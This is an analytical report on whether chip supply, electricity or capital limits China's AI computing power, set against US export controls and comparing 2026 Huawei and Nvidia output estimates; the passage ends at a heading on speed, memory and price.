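# Do chips, electricity or money limit China's AI computing power, and what follows for the race with the United States?

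## What a country's AI compute is made of, and how one input can limit it

AI compute is the capacity to do the calculations needed to train AI models and run them for users. It comes from AI chips, specialised processors that companies install by the thousand in data centres. A developer with more compute can train larger models and serve more people. Largely for that reason, the United States has restricted which chips and chipmaking machines firms may sell to China since October 2022.

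China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and also makes AI chips, but its technology companies spend a fraction of what American ones spend on data centres. Chips, electricity or money could each limit China's computing power, and people who follow the subject disagree about which one does. The answer matters because building more power stations does not give a country more computing power if it is short of chips.

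### Inside an AI chip

The word "chip" can mean a single piece of silicon (a die) or the finished package that holds several dies. Counts of AI chips usually refer to packages. In each package, the logic die does the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory dies, holds data and feeds it to the logic die. The HBM stacks sit beside the logic die because thousands of very short wires can carry far more data per second than a connection across a circuit board. Both usually rest on an interposer, a slab of silicon that contains the wiring. Joining these parts is called advanced packaging. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, puts the largest possible logic die at about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more arithmetic in one package place several logic dies side by side. The Blackwell chip from Nvidia, the American market leader, has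 two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM.

Nvidia designs its chips but does not manufacture them. TSMC of Taiwan makes the logic dies, and SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply HBM. China has a parallel supply chain. Huawei, the telecoms and electronics group, designs the Ascend line of AI chips, and Cambricon is a smaller rival. SMIC, the country's biggest chip manufacturer, makes logic dies, and CXMT makes memory. The two chains have always overlapped to some extent. Epoch AI cites a teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip that found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix.

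Chipmaking advances in generations called process nodes, with names such as 7 nm and 3 nm, and each new node fits more transistors into a square millimetre. Progress depends heavily on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones, which use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and the Netherlands has barred it from selling them to China since 2019. Chinese factories use older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines and compensate by printing one pattern in several passes. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, compares this to building up a detailed image from several simpler stencils. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC reached 7 nm this way in 2022, but each extra pass takes machine time and adds another chance of error.

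Errors matter because they lower yield, the share of dies that work. Defects land on a silicon wafer more or less at random. If there are D defects per square millimetre, the chance that a die of area A has none is about e^(−D×A), so yield falls exponentially as dies get bigger. In an example from Epoch AI, a defect density that gives a 137 mm² phone chip a yield of 70% would give an 800 mm² die a yield of only 12%. A wafer also has room for nearly six times as many of the small dies, so it produces roughly thirty times as many good ones. Packaging causes further losses, since one bad joint can waste several working dies and the memory beside them.

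Unnamed industry insiders estimate that roughly 40% of advanced chips made with older lithography tools work, compared with the usual 80%, according to *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* in the Hindustan Times. If that rough estimate is about right, a Chinese factory needs two wafers to produce as many working chips as a foreign factory gets from one.

### Counting compute

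One AI chip may do many times the work of another, so Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, which first shipped in 2022. Its *AI Chip Sales* database calculates these by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the H100's figure, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's Ascend 950DT does about half as many as an H100, so a million of them would count as roughly 500,000.

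Epoch AI calls this an imperfect proxy because it relies on specifications on paper. First, it leaves out memory bandwidth. Huawei's 950DT scores half an H100 on arithmetic, but it moves data in and out of memory about as fast as an H100 does. Generating an answer requires reading the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so the score of one half understates the chip's performance on that task.

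Software can matter even more. On the same Nvidia system, the analysis firm SemiAnalysis measured 1,920 tokens (fragments of text) per second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another. The score also leaves out networking. Each chip in Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others in the rack but only about 100 to chips outside it, so the same number of chips can do very different amounts of useful work depending on how they are connected.

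Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips probably perform worse in practice than their ratings in H100-equivalents would suggest. Comparisons on this measure therefore need a wide margin of error. A twentyfold gap is large enough to be real, but a gap of one and a half times might not reflect any difference in computing power.

### The smallest of three quantities

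A chip without electricity does nothing, and neither does a power line to an empty hall. So the compute that a country adds in a year is, to a first approximation, the smallest of three quantities:

compute added = min (chips it can obtain, chips its available power can run, chips its available money can buy)

Whichever of chips, electricity and money can support the fewest working chips limits a country's AI computing power. For example, a hypothetical country can obtain 1 million identical chips this year, from its own factories and from abroad. Its utilities can connect 3 gigawatts of new data centres. Each chip is rated at 1 kilowatt, but servers, networking and cooling double that (Epoch AI uses about the same ratio for real data centres), so the country has enough power for 1.5 million chips. Its companies have $80 billion to spend. Each chip costs $25,000, plus $15,000 for its share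 of the servers and buildings, so they have enough money for 2 million. The country can therefore add only 1 million chips this year, and chip supply is the binding constraint.

| Invented country, millions of chips | Obtainable | Power can run | Money can buy | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Power doubles | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Money doubles | 1.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
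| Chip supply doubles | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Doubling the electricity supply would not increase the country's computing power, because only a million chips are available. Doubling the money wouldn't either, and in practice it would mostly raise the price of those chips. Doubling the number of chips would increase computing power by only half, because there is only enough electricity to run 1.5 million.

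A weak chip usually needs more electricity than a good one to do the same amount of computation. When the columns are measured in H100-equivalents, weak chips therefore lower the figure for electricity as well as the figure for chips. A country with plenty of power to run Nvidia's chips might have less to spare if it ran chips made at home.

A single input can also limit chip production. Each package needs logic dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging capacity, and whichever runs short limits how many packages can be made. Epoch AI thinks HBM is the binding constraint on Huawei's production in 2026. It adds that if Huawei paired less memory with each unit of arithmetic, its HBM would stretch further, but each chip would need more logic silicon, and SMIC's wafer output might then become the constraint.

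The formula is too rigid in two ways. First, engineers can substitute one part for another. Huawei appears to build one version of its current chip, the Ascend 950PR, with slower ordinary memory instead of HBM, which leaves the chip suited to fewer jobs. Second, the limits loosen over time. All three are nearly fixed within a single year, but over five years a country can use money to build factories and power stations, unless it lacks a machine that nobody is allowed to sell it. The formula is therefore most reliable when applied to one year at a time.

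### How to tell which limit binds

Nobody publishes figures for the chips, electricity and money available for AI, so analysts have to infer which one is the limit from the symptoms of a shortage. When chips are short, prices rise and buyers queue or pay smugglers extra. When power is short, finished chips sit idle until they can be connected to the grid. When money or demand is short, sellers hold unsold stock and customers cancel orders.

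Each of these signs can mislead. Rising prices in China may reflect a worldwide shortage rather than a Chinese one. Epoch AI notes that even Nvidia, the largest buyer of HBM, is cutting the memory in its flagship chip for 2027 because of cost and scarce supply. Idle chips may be waiting for working software or for customers. Chips may also go unsold because the government advised against buying them, not because buyers lacked money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Chinese regulators raised security concerns about one Nvidia chip after Washington had licensed it for sale, and effectively blacklisted another. The signs are more reliable in combination. If prices are rising while data centres that have power stand empty, it is hard to explain both by anything other than a shortage of chips.

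### Production, purchases and stock

The number of chips a country produces in a year can differ greatly from the number its companies acquire, since they may also import or smuggle chips. Both differ from the installed stock, which is all the chips accumulated over the years that still run. CSIS projected that China would have about 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025: 2.69 million Nvidia chips modified for the Chinese market and 1.9 million Huawei Ascends. This dated projection assumed that Nvidia's deliveries would go ahead, and it left out smuggled chips. By that count, nearly three-fifths of the stock came from abroad, so counting only Huawei's production would have missed most of it. Chinese companies can also rent compute in other countries without any chips entering China.

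The three-input model describes additions to the stock, which are hard to date precisely. Epoch AI assumes that five months pass between the start of work on a wafer and the finished chip. Its sales database counts chips on delivery, though some may not go online until much later. The database also doesn't subtract retired chips, but this matters little for now because sales have grown so fast that the last two years' deliveries make up most of the stock.

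A national total also does not show who holds the chips. CSIS argues that China does not need to match the American total, only to have enough chips in one place for a single laboratory to keep up. That may be right for a training run of a given size, but CSIS also expects training runs to keep growing, which would increase the number of chips the laboratory needs.

### The export controls that matter here

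The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the American rules. Most of them require a licence, which BIS can refuse.

- October 2022: BIS restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, among them Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of the equipment for making such chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips.
- October 2023: BIS closed that gap with limits on a chip's total processing performance and on its performance density. Nvidia then designed the weaker H20. In the same year the Netherlands extended its own curbs to ASML's best DUV machines.
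- December 2024: BIS brought HBM under control, along with 24 types of chipmaking equipment, and added 140 entities to its Entity List of firms that need a licence to buy American technology, as BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) sets out. Compliance with some of the controls became compulsory only on 31 December.
- January to September 2025: The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would scrap it. BIS also imposed a licence requirement on the H20, then approved sales by August in return for 15% of the proceeds. In September it withdrew a standing authorisation that had let Samsung and SK Hynix supply their Chinese plants without individual licences, with effect from the end of the year.
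- January 2026: BIS moved Nvidia's more powerful H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, and a 25% tariff accompanied the change, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).
- November 2026: BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access to American chips through data centres in third countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide companies with headquarters in China with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is the equivalent of only about 760 H100s. The rule also formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule.
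- December 2026, not yet law: The journalist Maggie Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking tools to the annual defence bill. One of them, the MATCH Act, would cover most of the DUV machines that ASML can still sell to China, and would give allied governments eight months to fall into line.

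## Four views of what holds Chinese compute back

The export controls make sense only if China can't easily get computing power some other way. Many people who follow the subject think it can't, and that chips will remain the limit for years. Others expect electricity to decide the race, some think Chinese companies could spend far more than they do, and some believe the chip shortage is real but will soon pass. These views conflict less than their holders tend to suggest, because they concern different countries (China or the United States) and different years (2026 or 2030).

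### Chips are the limit, and export controls keep it there

Epoch AI, which uses Huawei as a stand-in for the whole Chinese industry, finds that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and that each chip is far less powerful. These two shortfalls multiply, so Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but provide less than 4% as much total computing power.

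Export controls limit both the number and the performance of Chinese chips, because Huawei can't legally buy foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and SMIC can't buy the best lithography machines. More money or more power stations wouldn't quickly solve either problem.

Epoch AI expects the bottleneck to shift. Memory holds Huawei back in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* similarly forecasts that SMIC would have enough capacity by the end of 2025 to stop being the bottleneck. By 2028, Epoch AI thinks, Chinese memory makers will have closed much of the gap, and the weakness of each chip will matter more. This shift is important because the two problems have different solutions. Chinese firms can expand memory production, though slowly. To make much denser chips, they need machines that foreign companies may not sell them, or a workaround that Huawei does not plan to use in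 its AI chips until 2030. Nvidia also keeps improving its chips from a better starting point, so Huawei could carry out all its plans and still be far behind in 2030.

*China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches the same conclusion by elimination. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote it in December 2025 to oppose President Trump's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. He thinks China equals or beats the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, which leaves hardware as the only source of the American lead. He also expects China's chip shortage to get worse even as output rises, because production is growing linearly while demand for compute grows exponentially.

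McGuire argues that Chinese technology companies spend little because they can't get the chips to put in data centres, so their spending should jump as soon as chips become available. He calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would probably give China more new compute that year than it could make for itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

Many leaders of Chinese AI companies agree with him. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, as saying that "money has never been the problem for us" and blaming the bans on advanced chips. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says leaders of Alibaba and Tencent have also called chips their main constraint. These statements aren't conclusive, because an executive whose models trail American ones would rather blame Washington than his own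 budget. DeepSeek also grew out of a hedge fund, so it has never been short of money the way most start-ups are.

Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 after Washington had agreed to license it. This counts against McGuire's view, because a country desperate for compute should take whatever it can get. McGuire thinks Beijing was almost certainly holding out for something better, but the officials may have cared more about building up Huawei than about easing a shortage.

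### Electricity will decide the race

Nobody in this debate disputes that China has more electricity than the United States. The argument is about whether that matters.

OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2025), thinks China's lead in electricity matters a great deal. In a letter to the White House, he warned of an "electron gap" because China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51. OpenAI's public version of the argument, *Seizing the AI opportunity*, calls electrons "the new oil". Lehane worried that American companies would have the money and the chips but not enough electricity to run the chips. He did not claim that China has more chips. Buyers often wait more than two years for critical grid equipment, he wrote, and one transmission line in the Midwest took 13 years to complete. He asked the government to aim for 100 gigawatts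 of new capacity a year.

Elon Musk made a similar argument at Davos in January 2026, in a conversation that the World Economic Forum published. He said that chip production is growing exponentially while the electricity supply grows by a few per cent a year, and that the industry might be making "more chips than we can turn on" before the end of 2026. He named China as the exception because it is adding electricity so fast.

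Lehane and Musk were both describing an American problem. If they are right, electricity becomes the limit on computing power in the United States, while chips may still be the limit in China. China would then gain ground without making more chips, because the United States could not use some of its own. Only the electricity camp predicts this, and the prediction is easy to check because finished chips should be sitting in American warehouses for lack of a grid connection.

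To overtake the United States, though, China would also have to turn its spare electricity into computing power. It could do this by obtaining more foreign chips, which it could connect quickly, or by running more chips to make up for weak ones. Huawei already does the latter to some extent. Its CloudMatrix 384, a system that links 384 Ascend chips, draws nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia equipment, according to Tom's Hardware. That is a serious drawback in Virginia, where data centres compete for grid connections, but much less of one in a country with power to spare. Huawei still has to make the 384 chips, however, and cheap electricity does not increase the number available.

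So far the evidence is against Musk's timetable. In May 2026, CNAS, a Washington national-security think tank, described chip production as a binding constraint on that year's AI buildout, because makers of chips and their parts could not expand fast enough to meet demand (CNAS, 2026). As long as chips are short everywhere, the United States won't have the national chip surplus that Musk predicted, although individual data centres may still wait for power.

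Both men also had interests at stake. Lehane's letter asked for tax credits, loans and faster permits that would help companies like his. Musk's companies make solar equipment, and in the same conversation he promoted data centres in orbit. But both work for companies that build data centres, so they know how long it takes to get one connected.

### Chinese companies could spend more and choose not to

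Some Chinese commentators blame their country's technology companies. Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter, ChinAI. The newsletter's *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants* summarises an article by the Jinduan Research Institute that drew 80,000 views on a Chinese platform within a few days. Jinduan found that the combined capital expenditure of seven large Chinese internet companies was a sixth of that of four American ones in 2020, and a tenth by 2024.

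Jinduan calls export controls "the excuse" that many Chinese companies give for their low investment. It points out that in 2024 Tencent spent more than twice as much on share buybacks, dividends and debt repayment as on capital expenditure. It also describes a vicious circle. Few Chinese businesses use AI, so data centres earn a poor return and technology companies build few of them. These companies then fall further behind their American competitors, which attract more users and become harder to catch.

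The strongest point in Jinduan's favour is that Chinese companies were already spending only a sixth as much as American ones in 2020, two years before the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips. Those restrictions can't have caused the whole gap, though they may have caused some of the widening since then. The American companies were also much bigger to begin with, and the totals include spending unrelated to AI.

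Other parts of the article are weaker. Tencent's buybacks show that it had cash, but a company that can't get the chips it wants might well return its cash to shareholders. Jinduan also cites DeepSeek's sudden success as proof that export controls matter little, even though DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia chips and its founder complains about the bans. Ding warns that such articles often give no sources. He could not confirm Jinduan's claim that fewer than 15% of Chinese companies use AI, and he found it odd that the comparison leaves out ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

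A more charitable explanation for low spending is that the companies are right to be careful. One reader of Ding's newsletter commented that heavy investment makes no business sense in China, where consumers won't pay for subscriptions and businesses are slow to adopt new technology. Expectations about AI also matter. Chris Miller (2025), a historian of the chip industry, told a Senate committee that he doubts AI will cross a threshold and suddenly leap ahead. He expects it to transform the economy through many different applications over many years. This was his own opinion, not Beijing's, but any Chinese executive or official who shares it has little reason to hurry. A country that builds its data centres three years late would lose three years of profits in a slow transformation, but might lose much more if AI did leap ahead.

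Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology, takes a position between Jinduan and McGuire. He told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese AI laboratories, particularly start-ups, are short of compute because of both export controls and limited capital. This seems plausible because the companies differ so much. Tencent has plenty of cash but may lack chips, while a start-up may lack the money to rent the chips that are available.

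Low spending could result from a lack of chips, money or enthusiasm, so it can't by itself show who is right. A better test is how companies act when they are free to buy. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all placed large orders for the H20 in early 2025, before Washington imposed a licence requirement in April. If Jinduan is right, they should have left many of the chips unsold. The orders are good evidence that the biggest companies wanted more chips than they had, but not that they would have matched American spending without the restrictions.

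### The chip shortage is real but will pass

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has said that "China is right behind us. We're very, very close." Blablová and Rahman partly agree. In July 2025, they found that the best Western chips were about three times as fast as the best Chinese ones, down from roughly ten times in 2018. They still expected China to remain at least one generation behind, because it could not make enough chips and its software was poor. Huang also had a reason to praise his competitors, because he was lobbying President Trump to let Nvidia sell in China, and export controls look pointless if Huawei is about to catch up anyway.

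Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, has acknowledged that a single Ascend chip, which Huawei makes, can't match one of Nvidia's. But he said that Huawei's large systems, which it calls SuperPoDs, were the most powerful in the world and would remain so for years, as IEEE ComSoc, an engineering society's technology blog, reported.

These systems are designed to make thousands of weak chips work almost as one machine. Huawei's next system is meant to join 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. The design suits mixture-of-experts models, a common type of AI model that contains many small sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. Spreading the sub-networks over thousands of chips gives each chip less to store and do. The chips have to exchange data constantly, but most of the messages are tiny, so slower links do less harm.

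Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best in this area, but also describes a serious weakness. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can send data to every other chip at full speed. In Huawei's system of 8,192 chips, data for a distant chip has to pass through several shared links, which can become congested. The system's performance therefore depends on how well its software keeps most of the traffic local. Huawei has not published the network measurements that outsiders would need to judge how well the system works.

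Export controls might also backfire by helping Huawei improve its software. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete the training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Developers who can't get Nvidia chips have to keep trying, and the faults they find can be fixed by Huawei before the next developer runs into them. Epoch AI thinks this process could speed up Huawei's progress, although it has barely begun. Huawei's chip-design arm is more optimistic. It said in 2026 that the software barrier had come down over the previous 18 months, according to the Russian trade publication ServerNews. DeepSeek has since released tools that make Ascend chips easier to use.

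Chinese officials are adding to this demand by pressing companies to buy domestic chips. Xu tells buyers that Ascend chips may be slower but that Huawei can guarantee the supply. Someone planning a data centre for the next five years may prefer a slow chip that is sure to arrive to a fast one that the American or Chinese government could block next month. Xu says that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, but this is less impressive than it would have been a few years ago, because the two governments have kept most of Nvidia's products out.

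Xu also admits that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand in China alone. He therefore largely agrees with Epoch AI and McGuire about the present situation, and disagrees mainly about how long it will last. In *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a ChinaTalk interview, McGuire replied to the argument about large systems. He accepts that Huawei can link its chips without much loss, but says it doesn't gain much if it puts 15,000 chips in each system and can make only four such systems. This seems right for national totals, though a single laboratory might need only a handful of such systems.

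Epoch AI observes that Chinese developers still take Nvidia hardware when they can get it. If Huawei is right, they will soon choose its Ascend chips over Nvidia's.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the argument depends on how much compute China makes. "Right behind us" could describe Huawei's best chip, its best system or its total output, and Huawei is much closer to Nvidia in some of these than in others. Estimates of total output also depend on how many chips Huawei has made from stockpiled and smuggled parts, which it cannot rely on forever.

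Everyone cited here expects Huawei to make more compute each year, so a doubling of its output would not show who is right. If its output grew faster than Nvidia's, that would count against McGuire, who expects Huawei's output to shrink as a share of Nvidia's through 2027. It would be consistent with Epoch AI's forecast that the gap between Nvidia's output and what Huawei can make with Chinese memory alone will halve between 2026 and 2028, though only from roughly 200-fold to 100-fold. Epoch AI would be wrong if Huawei came close to matching Nvidia by 2030. Whether that happens depends mostly on how quickly Chinese memory makers can expand and whether SMIC can make better chips with the machines it has.

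Whether power can replace chips depends partly on engineering. China can use its electricity to offset the poor efficiency of Ascend chips if thousands of them do nearly as much useful work together as their specifications suggest. If the chips spend much of their time waiting for data, the extra electricity is wasted. In either case, the number of chips limits China's total computing power.

Whether more money would buy more compute depends on who receives it. Larger budgets for Tencent and Alibaba might only raise chip prices this year, while memory makers could spend the money on new factories. Jinduan's complaint is about chip buyers, so even if it is correct, it doesn't show that chip makers are short of money.

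Letting China import chips freely would be the best test of these views. McGuire would expect Chinese companies to buy millions of chips and build some of the largest data centres in the world. Jinduan's argument implies that they would spend somewhat more but remain far behind American companies. If Lehane and Musk are right about electricity, China could switch on its new chips faster than the United States. Huawei might lose the captive customers who are helping it improve its software.

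Nobody has been able to run this test properly. Washington began to allow sales of the H200 in 2026, but ServerNews reports that Nvidia had shipped only small batches by the summer, worth less than 1% of its data-centre revenue. Because Washington licenses the sales and Beijing discourages the purchases, the low figure is weak evidence of how many chips Chinese companies want.

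## How many AI chips China makes, and how good they are

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It expects Nvidia to make about 5.9 million. Epoch based its Huawei estimate on the supply of memory, which every AI chip needs and Huawei can get from only a few places.

### Where the 1.5 million comes from

Huawei's total consists of three models, each with its own supply of memory:

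- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, whose slower, ordinary memory CXMT can probably already make in bulk.
- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, with Samsung HBM from a stockpile.
- 320,000 Ascend 950DTs, which need faster HBM. Epoch AI thinks CXMT and a smaller Chinese firm, XMC, can supply 240,000 of them and smugglers the other 80,000.

To estimate how many 910Cs Huawei could make, for example, Epoch AI starts with the 13 million 16-gigabyte HBM stacks that Chinese firms bought before the United States restricted HBM in December 2024. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or about 166 million gigabytes. It then subtracts the memory that went into earlier Ascends, allowing for the fifth of packages that fail. About 45 million gigabytes remain, enough for 280,000 working 910Cs with 128 gigabytes each at the same failure rate. Huawei also used smuggled memory in 2025, which left enough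 of the stockpile for another 150,000 910Cs.

The smuggling figures are the least certain. Epoch AI infers them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory and calls the result highly speculative. Without any smuggled memory, the total would drop to about 1.27 million.

The 750,000 figure matters more, because it is half the total and Epoch AI did not model it independently. It is a production target, and Huawei may miss it. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports the same target. Epoch AI also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. But that figure and the target may both come from people at Huawei, so the report is weaker confirmation than an independent estimate would be.

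### From chips to computing power

The H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second and both versions of the Ascend 950 do about 1,000 trillion, so each 950 counts as 0.51 of an H100. The older 910C has no hardware for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead. The 910C does roughly 750 trillion 16-bit operations a second and the H100 does 989 trillion, so each 910C counts as 0.76 of an H100.

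950PR and 950DT: 1,070,000 × 0.51 ≈ 540,000

910C: 430,000 × 0.76 ≈ 330,000

The sum is about 870,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's published figure, which uses less rounded inputs, is 880,000. Its figure for Nvidia is 23 million. The average Nvidia chip of 2026 therefore counts as 3.9 H100s and the average Ascend as 0.59. Multiplying Nvidia's advantages in number and speed gives its lead in total computing power:

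(5.9 ÷ 1.5) × (3.9 ÷ 0.59) ≈ 3.9 × 6.6 ≈ 26

Epoch AI rounds this to 25. Even if every uncertainty in the model broke Huawei's way, its output would be only 6% of Nvidia's.

An outside forecast supports Nvidia's side of the comparison fairly well. The research firm TrendForce expected Nvidia's shipments of high-end chips to grow by nearly 26% in 2026, according to *TrendForce：供應鏈尚須調校 增添Rubin延遲風險*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips in 2025, so that growth would bring the total to about 5.7 million. TrendForce also cut its forecast for Rubin, Nvidia's newest and fastest chip, from 29% of those shipments to 22% because of possible delays. Fewer Rubins would lower Nvidia's computing power by a larger percentage than its chip count. Still, Nvidia would have to fall short of the estimate by half for the gap to shrink to thirteenfold.

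### What the other counts count

Estimates of Huawei's output have been badly wrong before. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, and people familiar with Huawei's plans put the company's output at 300,000 to 400,000. In December, McGuire assumed 800,000, double the highest of these figures, to be deliberately generous to Huawei.

The aggressive assumption turned out to be about right. Huawei shipped 812,000 AI chips in 2025, according to figures from the Chinese outlet Guancha cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. The Commerce Department's estimate was too low by a factor of four, though it may have referred only to what Chinese factories could make unaided. Many of Huawei's chips that year contained foreign logic dies and memory.

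McGuire's middle case for 2026 is 1 million Huawei chips, which he put at under 3% of Nvidia's computing power. His aggressive case is 2 million chips, or 4%. Epoch AI's estimate falls halfway between the two chip counts. An error of several hundred thousand chips would greatly change the estimate of Huawei's output but barely change its computing power as a share of Nvidia's.

The market-research firm IDC counts all data-centre AI chips that companies ship in China, including Nvidia's. *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (Baptista and Pan, Reuters) gives IDC's total for the first half of 2026 as 2.008 million. Nvidia shipped 678,000 (34%), down 44% from a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000 (28%), up from a little over 300,000.

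At that rate, Huawei would ship only 1.14 million chips in the full year. To reach Epoch AI's 1.5 million, it would need to ship about 930,000 in the second half. This is possible, because full-scale shipments of the 950PR were due to begin only in the second half, and the 950DT comes in the fourth quarter. Epoch AI also counts chips when Huawei makes them, and some of those would not ship until 2027. But the IDC figures suggest that 1.5 million is more likely to be too high than too low.

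IDC's figure of 678,000 Nvidia chips in six months is hard to reconcile with Jensen Huang's statement that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has dropped to zero. IDC did not say which Nvidia chips it counted or whether they included smuggled ones. Huang may have meant only licensed sales of Nvidia's main AI chips.

The largest published figure for China's AI chip shipments probably comes from a mix-up. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times relayed a TrendForce forecast that China's shipments of high-end AI chips would rise by 83% in 2026 to 5 million. That implies shipments of about 2.7 million in 2025, a number that doesn't appear in Guancha's figures. Guancha counted about 4 million AI chips shipped in China in 2025 by all companies, including about 1.6 million by Chinese companies.

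Tom's Hardware applies TrendForce's 83% growth forecast only to chips that Chinese companies design, and does not mention the 5 million figure. *Nvidia ve AMD'ye Çin'de şok*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, attributes the 5 million to earlier forecasts of Chinese-made chips. Someone seems to have combined two forecasts that counted different things. Growth of 83% from 1.6 million would give about 3 million Chinese chips in 2026, a safer figure. Even 5 million chips as fast as the average Ascend would equal only 2.9 million H100-equivalents, an eighth of Nvidia's output.

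| Source | Period | What it counts | Millions of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Huawei's production | 1.5 |
| McGuire | 2026 | Huawei's production, middle and aggressive cases | 1.0 and 2.0 |
| IDC, in Baptista and Pan | January to June 2026 | Huawei's shipments in China | 0.57 |
| IDC, in Baptista and Pan | January to June 2026 | All companies' shipments in China | 2.01 |
| TrendForce, in Global Times | 2026 | "High-end" chips, makers unclear | 5.0 |

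TrendForce also predicted that Chinese designs would take nearly 90% of the market in 2026, but Tom's Hardware doubts that Chinese factories can make enough chips. To hold 90% of a market of 4 million chips, Chinese companies would have to ship 3.6 million, more than twice as many as in 2025. They could reach 90% more easily if the market shrank, but their rising share would then be a sign of scarcity.

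### Huawei is not the whole Chinese industry

Epoch AI and McGuire both use Huawei to represent China, but IDC's figures show that other Chinese companies also ship many chips. Excluding Nvidia's chips, the total for the first half of 2026 was 1.33 million. Huawei shipped 43% of those, or slightly more if AMD's are also excluded. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, had 7% of the whole market, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. Cambricon's share amounts to about 100,000 chips in six months, compared with about 116,000 in all of 2025.

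Some of these companies are past the experimental stage. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) reports that in May MetaX began mass-producing a chip made entirely with Chinese processes. In July, the computer maker Sugon switched on what it describes as the first Chinese cluster able to hold more than 100,000 domestic AI cards, according to Global Times.

Counting units exaggerates the importance of the smaller companies if their chips are weaker than Huawei's. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of the computing power in Chinese-made AI chips at 80%. To match Huawei's 43% share of units, the average Ascend would have to be about five times as powerful as the average chip from its Chinese rivals. That seems a lot, but the rivals do sell many small chips. In January 2026, Chinese chips for running models cost from 30,000 to 200,000 yuan (roughly $4,000 to $28,000), according to *華為、百度領軍 中國AI晶片出貨今明年大爆發*,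 a report on the Chinese-language news site 世界新聞網.

An engineer at a state-owned company, cited in the same report, tested several Chinese chips and found that Kunlunxin's P800 and an Alibaba chip both produced text faster than Nvidia's H20 when running models adapted to those chips. The result is respectable, but the H20 has less than a sixth of the H200's processing power, so a chip can beat it and still be far behind Nvidia's best.

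These shares give a rough range for China's total output. If Huawei provides 80% of Chinese computing power, the whole industry will make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If the other companies' chips are as good as Huawei's on average, so that Huawei's share of computing power is also 43%, the total is about 2 million. Across this range, Chinese output would be 5% to 9% of Nvidia's, instead of less than 4%. But Google, Amazon and AMD also design AI chips, so the American total would be larger than Nvidia's output alone.

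Dadao Times, a Chinese think tank, put China's share of the global supply of AI chips by value at 6% in the first half of 2026 and the American share at 94%, according to Global Times. China's share of computing power is probably lower than 6% if Chinese chips cost more for the same amount of arithmetic.

### Speed, memory and price

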